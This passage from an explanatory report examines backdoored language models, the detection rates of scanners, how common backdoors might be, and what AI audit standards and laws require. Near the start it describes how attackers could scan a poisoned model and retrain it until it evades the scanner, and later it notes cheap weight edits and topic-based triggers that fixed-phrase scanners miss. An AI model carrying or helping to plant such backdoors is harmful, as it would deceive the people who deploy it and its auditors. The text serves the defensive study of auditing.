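A scanner's sensitivity can differ greatly between kinds of backdoor. Tanveer adapted the leaking step of Microsoft's scanner and tried it on two Llama models. One had learned its backdoor from poisoned examples, and it leaked the malicious phrase in 31 of 39 samples, but never the trigger. He had made the other by editing the weights directly, so it had no poisoned examples to memorise, and none of its 39 samples contained the phrase or the trigger. This test proves little about the full scanner because it used only two models and a simplified version of the method. But if the full scanner caught 87.8% of backdoors from poisoned data and none from direct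 editing, and attackers used both methods equally often, its overall sensitivity would be 0.44.

When anybody can run a scanner, attackers can use it too. They can scan a backdoored model before uploading it and train another if the scanner flags it. For models uploaded by attackers who do this, the scanner's sensitivity is zero, however well it did in the laboratory. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest that producing a model that passes might not take long. For each of the five backdoored models that their scanner missed, they had trained two others that differed only in the random seed, and the scanner caught both every time. If it misses 12% of attempts at random, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average. Phi-4-mini would have been harder, because the scanner caught all 12 of its backdoored versions.

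Statisticians can estimate a test's sensitivity without knowing which individuals are infected. Lewis and Torgerson explain that a survey with one test gives one number, the apparent rate, but has three unknowns: the prevalence, the sensitivity and the specificity. Three tests on the same sample can produce eight patterns of results, such as "flag, flag, clean". Since the total is fixed, seven of the eight counts are independent, which equals the number of unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each test. Two tests on two populations with different prevalences also give enough counts.

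This works for cattle when the tests rely on different biology, because the calculation normally assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently. Backdoor scanners may well miss the same backdoors. Microsoft's scanner and its competitor BAIT, for example, would probably both miss a backdoor that slightly changes a ranking. The calculation would then overestimate the scanners' sensitivity, because a backdoored model that every scanner misses looks clean. Lewis and Torgerson describe statistical models that allow for shared mistakes, but these add unknowns. The calculation also needs a survey that includes some backdoored models. If the prevalence is one in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 models has a 90% chance of containing none.

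### Copies, closed models and attacks on one user

The survey of 1,000 models counts each model as independent evidence. But many models on a hub descend from the same few parents, so one poisoned parent could produce many backdoored copies. Suppose the 1,000 models fall into 100 families of ten, and every member of a family inherits any backdoor. The survey then has only 100 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 0.34% to 3.4%, or about 67,000 models. In practice, models don't always inherit a backdoor, so the right bound for such a sample would be between those two figures. Meletis and colleagues describe the same problem with animals on one farm, which tend to catch an infection together. Vets therefore choose farms first and then animals, and concentrate on groups with a higher risk. A survey of models could similarly sample families and scan the parents with particular care.

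A survey of a hub can't cover closed models or private repositories. Developers of closed models could scan their own models, but customers would have to trust the reported results. A low prevalence of backdoors among public uploads doesn't imply a low prevalence in either group, because different people make those models and have different opportunities to tamper with them.

A survey also misses models that somebody has already removed. A company that finds a backdoor may delete the model and tell nobody, especially if the discovery would embarrass it. A hub may take the files down before researchers can copy them. Unreported finds can also deprive other defenders of trigger examples, which they need to reconstruct an attacker's rule. Kaneko names investigations after an incident as one of the practical sources of these examples.

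The prevalence of backdoors on a hub can also be the wrong prior for a particular user. An attacker who wants to rob one bank might offer a model built for that bank's loan applications, or bribe a contractor who fine-tunes one. This would add at most one backdoored model to the two million on the hub, but the bank's risk could be high. The bank's auditor should base the prior on who had access to the model and who would profit from tampering with it. A hobbyist who downloads a popular model to summarise recipes probably faces less risk than the average suggests, since a backdoor would earn an attacker very little.

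### Are these backdoors rare, or has nobody looked?

The main argument that backdoored models are rare is that attackers have easier options, such as malicious model files. Nguyen and colleagues list others, including repositories with names similar to popular models and settings files that run code without any change to the model.

This argument compares two kinds of attack, so estimating how common one is requires a count of the other. The 2024 scan with MalHug found about one malicious model per 7,800 repositories. If backdoors in the weights were a tenth as common, about 26 in two million models would have one. The tenth is a guess, and the real ratio could rise as hubs block more malicious files and users switch to safer formats, because some attackers may then turn to the weights.

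The argument for a higher prevalence is that hardly anyone has looked for backdoors with suitable tools, and planting one has become easy. Tanveer needed 332 seconds to make Microsoft's small Phi-2 model respond to a trigger with a set word, and he changed only about 0.0002% of its parameters. His method is less dependable than this suggests. In the main runs, one on each of 18 models, it produced the exact planted text in eight, and a few of the other runs were incomplete. Even if the 13 unflagged models in Microsoft's test had been a random sample from a hub, that result would be compatible with a prevalence of up to 23%.

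Both sides have to explain why there is no confirmed case. Suppose a hub has *N* backdoored models and each has a probability *q* of being discovered and reported. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of no report at all is

$$P(\text{no report}) = (1-q)^N$$

If *q*, the chance that a given backdoored model is reported, is 1%, the chance of no reports falls below 5% once there are more than about 300 backdoored models. That threshold rises to about 3,000 if *q* is 0.1% and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%. People who disagree about whether backdoors are rare are in effect disagreeing about how often users would notice them.

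The first assumption seems right for crude backdoors in popular models, and the second for subtle ones in obscure fine-tuned copies. The argument that attackers have easier routes still applies to those copies, but much less to a patient attacker with one target. Backdoors in the weights are probably less common than malicious files, but there isn't enough evidence to quantify how common they are or how large the difference is.

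### What an auditor may write

Since no scan can show that a model is free of backdoors, the auditor's report should state exactly what the scan covered. For the company with the hiring software, it might read:

> The auditor ran the named version of the scanner on the model file whose SHA-256 hash is in the annex, using the settings listed there. The scanner looks for fixed phrases that make a language model give nearly the same answer to every question. It did not flag the file. The scanner's developers report that it detected 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors of this kind and flagged none of 13 clean models. The auditor did not measure these rates for hiring software or for this family of models. The scan did not test for triggers based on a topic or writing style, for backdoors that only change an applicant's rank, or for backdoors designed to evade this scanner. The result does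 not apply to copies of the model that have been compressed, compiled or trained further.

The sentence about rank matters most to this company because an attacker would want to change the ranking. A reader who saw only "no backdoor detected" would probably assume that the scan had checked for such a change.

The auditor may add a probability, but should state the prior, the sensitivity and the false positive rate behind it, and which of these are assumptions. Giving the probability for several sensitivities, such as 0.12% and 0.8% from a prior of 1%, makes the uncertainty easier to see. If the scanner does flag the file, the auditor should report the candidate trigger, the change in behaviour and whether they could reproduce it, and leave open who caused it unless there is separate evidence.

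According to *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens*, if all the tests in a properly designed survey are negative, one can conclude with a stated level of confidence that the prevalence is below the chosen threshold. A single positive result doesn't show that the prevalence is above the threshold. Someone who scanned 1,000 randomly chosen models from a hub and got no flags could therefore write that, if the scanner detects at least 88% of backdoors, fewer than 0.34% of the models on that hub on that date had one, with 95% confidence. The sentence needs the condition about the scanner because without it, it would claim something that nobody has measured.

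## Why there is no agreed audit standard, and what has been proposed

The auditor of the hiring software had no standard specifying which tests to run, what score to require or how to word the result. Writers on AI auditing give several reasons for this. Nobody has a reference test with known error rates, auditors often can't see the weights or training data, and experts disagree about whether to audit the model, the system around it or the developer. Models also change after an audit, few people are qualified to do audits, and the company being audited usually pays for the audit. Some of these reasons hardly apply to downloaded models, and others would make a standard worse without preventing one.

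### The missing reference test

Semgrep says that the industry has no reliable way to detect backdoors in models. Researchers measured the error rates of published scanners on small sets of backdoors, most of which they planted themselves. A standards committee therefore can't name a test and state how often it fails. Trend Micro notes that a language model's answers vary so much that it is often unclear which ones to expect. Before measuring any errors, the committee would also have to agree on which test models count as backdoored, and harmless fingerprints and natural triggers make that difficult.

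This technical obstacle is the most serious, but the TrojAI programme partly overcame it for other kinds of model by testing detectors on models it kept secret. That didn't lead to an agreed audit standard, partly because the methods often failed on a different kind of AI. The programme's purpose was also to fund research, so nobody was responsible for turning its results into criteria for buyers. A similar collection of language models would need an organisation to pay for it, keep the models secret and add new kinds of backdoor as attackers changed their methods.

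### Access, scope and models that change

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of leading companies' models had only black-box access. This helps explain why nobody has standardised white-box tests for online services, but not why there is no standard for downloaded models, whose weights anyone can examine. Auditors of downloaded models lack the training data, which developers could share but usually don't.

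Developers have some good reasons for refusing auditors access to closed models, such as trade secrets and privacy law. Companies planning a merger handle the same problem by letting a few people study confidential files in an isolated "clean room". For AI, Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used software called PySyft and protected areas of NVIDIA chips to run evaluations without revealing either side's secrets. So far this has worked only on small models that aren't in commercial use. Access to closed models is therefore mostly an institutional problem with some technical work left, whereas auditors have nobody to negotiate with when a model comes from a pseudonymous uploader.

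The disagreement about what to audit also concerns how much of an organisation to examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor might approve a company's main product without ever seeing a version with weaker safeguards that the company made for one customer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that separates audits of an organisation's processes from audits of its technology, and that found little exchange between the researchers who study each.

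Each choice of what to audit leaves out something that matters for backdoors. Scanning the weights doesn't show whether the company has given the model access to passwords, and auditing the company's procedures may not reveal what is in the weights. Someone auditing a model uploaded by a stranger has no developer to examine and can check only the model and the user's own system. A standard for downloaded models could start with those two, without resolving the larger dispute over what to audit.

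Changes are a bigger problem for online services than for downloaded models, because the provider can replace the weights, filters or hidden instructions at any time. There is no consensus on how large a change should trigger another audit. Other fields have rules for this. For example, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. For a downloaded file, the hash shows whether anything has changed, and the remaining technical question is how far a test result applies to a compressed or compiled copy.

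### Who would do the audits, and who would pay

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of the most capable models at specialised non-profits and government institutes. METR, one of the best-known non-profits, has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Most outside evaluators who get non-public information focus on dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour, so even fewer will have experience with backdoors.

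If 300 people each audited one model a week, they would need about 128 years to audit the two million models on Hugging Face. Not all of those models need auditing, but a standard that required weeks of expert work could probably be applied to only a tiny share of downloads. The shortage of auditors is also partly a result of having no standard, because few firms will train staff for a service that no rule requires and no customer can compare with a competitor's.

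Financial auditing has had detailed standards for decades even though audited companies pay their auditors, so payment by the client doesn't explain why AI auditing has no agreed standard. Payment can make audits worse, though, because it gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a small number of large clients.

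The user of an outside model would often hire the auditor directly and has good reason to want an honest answer, although a manager who has promised to launch next month may prefer a clean report. Funding is a harder problem, because most uploaded models don't earn anyone enough to cover the cost of an audit. Thousands of companies may use the same free model, and each would rather another company paid for the audit.

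| Proposed reason | Technical or institutional? | Does it explain the gap for online services? | Does it explain the gap for downloaded models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference test with known error rates | Mainly technical | Yes | Yes |
| No access to weights | Mainly institutional | Yes | No |
| No access to training data | Mainly institutional | Yes | Yes |
| Disagreement about what to audit | Institutional | Partly | Only slightly |
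| Models change after the audit | Both | Yes | Only for altered copies |
| Few qualified auditors | Institutional | Partly | Partly |
| The audited company pays | Institutional | No, but it weakens audits | No, since the user often pays |

### How financial auditing copes with imperfect tests

Financial auditors can't check every transaction in a large company, and a determined fraudster can forge the documents they do check. They still have standards for gathering evidence and stating conclusions. Auditors and reviewers give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. Their rules also distinguish errors from fraud, because mistakes are easier to find than something a person has hidden. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the standards let the auditor count that against it.

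After the Enron accounting scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors of listed companies and inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would have several tiers, and auditors could earn endorsements in specialities such as information security.

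The comparison with financial auditing is more encouraging for reporting than for detection. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out not to exist. The audits had failed badly, but the failure eventually became public, and regulators could study its causes. A financial auditor can also ask a bank whether a deposit exists, but a model auditor has no equivalent source to ask about a backdoor, and the backdoor's victims may never discover it.

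Auditors of models would have to create this feedback artificially. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would expose carelessness, but two auditors who run the same scanner will agree even when the scanner misses a backdoor. A blind test on models with planted backdoors would show whether the auditors' conclusions are correct.

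### The four AI Assurance Levels

The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues has more than 40 authors from universities, non-profits and companies. It proposes audits of frontier developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much an auditor examines directly and how much they take on trust. The cost and timing estimates are rough:

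| Level | What the auditor gets | Length | Estimated cost | Feasible when, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | API access to several versions of a system, with some safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box access to one or more systems; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
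| 3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any process or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, checks of the hardware and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At Level 1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At Level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and compares statistical signatures to confirm that customers are getting the audited model, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

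They consider Level 3 very difficult at present and Level 4 infeasible. One problem is that the auditor must establish that the company hasn't left anything out. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The paper suggests compute accounting, which tracks how the company's chips have been used. If the chips could have done 100 units of work and the declared projects account for 90, any undeclared model used at most 10.

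This limits large secret training runs much better than it limits backdoors. ProjectDiscovery reportedly planted its backdoor in a Qwen model for under $50, an amount of computing that would be too small to notice in a frontier developer's accounts.

The other problems are that auditors at the higher levels need the information companies most want to protect, and that they need to notice important changes as they happen. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could let a company prove a statement about a model without revealing the model, but they still need too much computation for practical use at this scale.

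### Which level could find a hidden backdoor

Whether Level 2 is enough to find a backdoor depends on who hid it. If an outsider poisoned the training data, the company has no reason to obstruct the auditor, and Level 2 might be enough in principle. For example, Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on about 260 billion tokens of text that included 250 poisoned documents. An auditor who received a random 1% of the documents would have a 92% chance of getting at least one of the poisoned ones (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92).

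Recognising it would be much harder. On average, the sample would contain two or three poisoned documents among roughly 1.5 million, assuming all the documents were of similar length. Software could pick out pages of random tokens but might well overlook fluent text with a subtle purpose. At Level 3, the auditor would also have the other 99% of the data, so a search for repeated phrases could use all 250 examples.

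If the company itself planted the backdoor, Levels 1 and 2 offer little protection, because the company chooses much of what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues expect Level 3 to reveal most concealment and Level 4 to reveal deliberate deception even by a well-funded company. These are predictions about audits that nobody has carried out. Better access also doesn't make a scanner more sensitive, so a Level 4 auditor could prove exactly which data and computers produced a model and still not know what an unusual phrase makes it do.

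The proposal mainly covers closed-weight models from large companies, whereas many outside models are altered copies from unknown uploaders. An audit of Alibaba would not have revealed the contractor who poisoned the signed Qwen copy, because the poisoning happened at another firm. But tests that compare a copy with its parent model assume that the parent is clean, and an audit of the parent would make that assumption easier to defend. Audited models could also ease the shortage of probably clean models for measuring false positive rates.

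### A framework tried in two organisations

Kim and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, propose a framework for ordinary organisations that build or use AI. They prefer "assurance" to "audit". In their usage, an audit mainly examines a finished system's results and faults. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life and helps them improve it.

They set five requirements for the framework. It should:

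- assess both the process and its outcomes;
- cover every stage of a system's life and everybody involved;
- give clear instructions;
- recommend specific improvements;
- have evidence that it is usable and effective.

The assessor starts with a table showing who is responsible for what at each stage. They interview each group using prepared questions, then rate the system against a rubric of good practice. The template for the final report is partly based on business accounting.

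The researchers tried the framework on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the framework works in different organisations and reveals problems specific to each system, and say that assessors need flexibility and should pay attention to timing. The researchers carried out both trials themselves, so it is less clear how well other assessors could follow the same instructions. The experts judged how useful the framework seemed, which is weaker evidence than using it.

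The framework's interviews could establish who at the hiring company chose a model from a pseudonymous uploader, and why. This is useful because a bad choice of supplier may be easier to correct than a backdoor is to find. But the assessor couldn't interview the uploader, and the company's staff can't report a backdoor they don't know about. Only a test of the model could reveal it, and the framework would need to take that test from another source.

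### Two proposals from security vendors

Semgrep calls for independent auditors and standards for recording where models come from. It compares AI with ordinary software, where customers can rely on outside researchers, penetration testers and public lists of vulnerabilities as well as the vendor's word. It also wants developers to let outsiders check their data, how they filtered it and how they trained the model. This last request is the most useful because independent auditors would have the same imperfect scanners as everyone else, but access to the data would let them look for poisoned examples directly. Semgrep doesn't say what the auditors should test or what a model must do to pass.

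Trend Micro, another security vendor, has a more specific proposal, the Model Artifact Trust Standard. It would extend the AI part of the SPDX format for bills of materials. Each model would come with five kinds of record:

- the sources of its training data and how the developer collected and processed them;
- a full list of the software, weights and settings it depends on;
- cryptographic hashes of the weights;
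- the history of its fine-tuning;
- evidence about its behaviour, including a summary of tests for triggers.

The last item matters most here because it would make a backdoor test part of a model's standard paperwork. But the proposal doesn't specify the test or require an error rate. A publisher could honestly fill in the field after trying a hundred common words as triggers and finding that none had any effect. For the poisoned Qwen copy, the other four records could all have been correct. The standard would make affected copies easier to trace after somebody found the backdoor.

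Trend Micro also suggests a network for sharing information about attacks on AI. This could eventually supply examples of real backdoors, which would help researchers learn how well their tests work outside the laboratory. The company promotes its own security platform in the same article, so it has a commercial interest in describing the problem as urgent, though this doesn't make the proposed records less useful.

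### What the new Illinois and California laws require

Illinois adopted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law requires annual independent audits, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The comparable laws in California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

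This duty falls on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The report must explain any failure to comply, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

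The law also requires the auditor to be independent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment can't depend on the result. The developer still hires the auditor, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract may feel some pressure.

The law covers backdoors only indirectly. Developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A backdoor that helps someone build a biological weapon could qualify, but one that moves a job applicant up a list would not. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the subjects that developers must address. Levi and colleagues note that developers must also explain how they protect unreleased weights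 from unauthorised changes. This requirement would cover an intruder who edits the weights, but it fits poisoned data less well, because the developer's own authorised training then produces the backdoor.

California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A news report by Ramos says that the governor signed the bill together with SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of compliance with state law.

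Registered auditors must not have interests that could impair their independence, audit their own work, or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They can't assign anyone the client employed in a relevant role within the previous 12 months. The team as a whole must have the necessary skills. Accountants can meet some of these rules by following their own professional standards.

Two other provisions would suit a backdoor audit well. An auditor who claims that a method is accurate, such as by advertising 88% sensitivity, must describe the basis for the claim when registering, although they may redact trade secrets. The audit report must also state what the auditor didn't assess and where the evidence or access was insufficient.

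Neither law requires anyone to look for backdoors in a downloaded model. A pseudonymous uploader is unlikely to meet the Illinois revenue threshold, and a company doesn't become a frontier developer just by using the uploaded model. In California, a backdoor scan would be a covered audit only if the company needed it to comply with a state law. AB 1405 also requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so for now auditors can choose which backdoor test to use.

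### Would an early standard do more harm than good?

Some people reasonably argue that no standard is better than a bad one. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid criteria can turn audits into box-ticking. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that people who must meet a target work towards it and lose sight of its purpose. They add that traditional standards take years to update, while AI can change within months.

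Suppose a standard required every published model to pass a particular scanner for fixed trigger phrases. Attackers would run the scanner too, and if a model failed, they could train another and try again, or use a topic as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. Buyers would see the same certificate on clean models and on backdoored ones that had passed.

The certificate could even leave a buyer worse off. A clean result from a scanner with low sensitivity barely reduces the probability of a backdoor. If the buyer then lets the model access passwords that were previously off limits, the small gain from the scan will not make up for the lost protection. Financial auditing has a milder version of this problem, since many people believe that an audit rules out fraud.

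A standard can still specify how auditors report their tests before it sets a pass mark. It could require the details in the sample report on the hiring software, such as the file's hash, the scanner's settings and the number of models used to measure each error rate. Readers would learn much more from "no false alarms on 13 clean models" than from "no false alarms".

Parts of this already exist. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published AEF-1, a standard that covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work and limits on access and publication. Brundage and colleagues also recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success before an evaluation begins. If a backdoor scanner offers several scores, this would prevent the auditor from trying them all and reporting only the most convenient.

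Vendors can also game a reporting standard. A vendor could test its scanner on crude backdoors that any scanner would find and truthfully report a sensitivity of 99%. An independent organisation would therefore need to choose the test models and keep them secret, as in TrojAI. Small companies may also struggle to interpret a page of error rates and ask only whether the model passed.

Even so, the case for starting with reporting rules is stronger than the case for waiting. Auditors can already sell backdoor scans and describe the results however they like, so waiting doesn't prevent false confidence. Reporting rules would also go out of date more slowly than a rule that named one scanner. A pass mark could come later and vary by use, since a bank that lets a model approve loans needs a stricter one than a hobbyist does.
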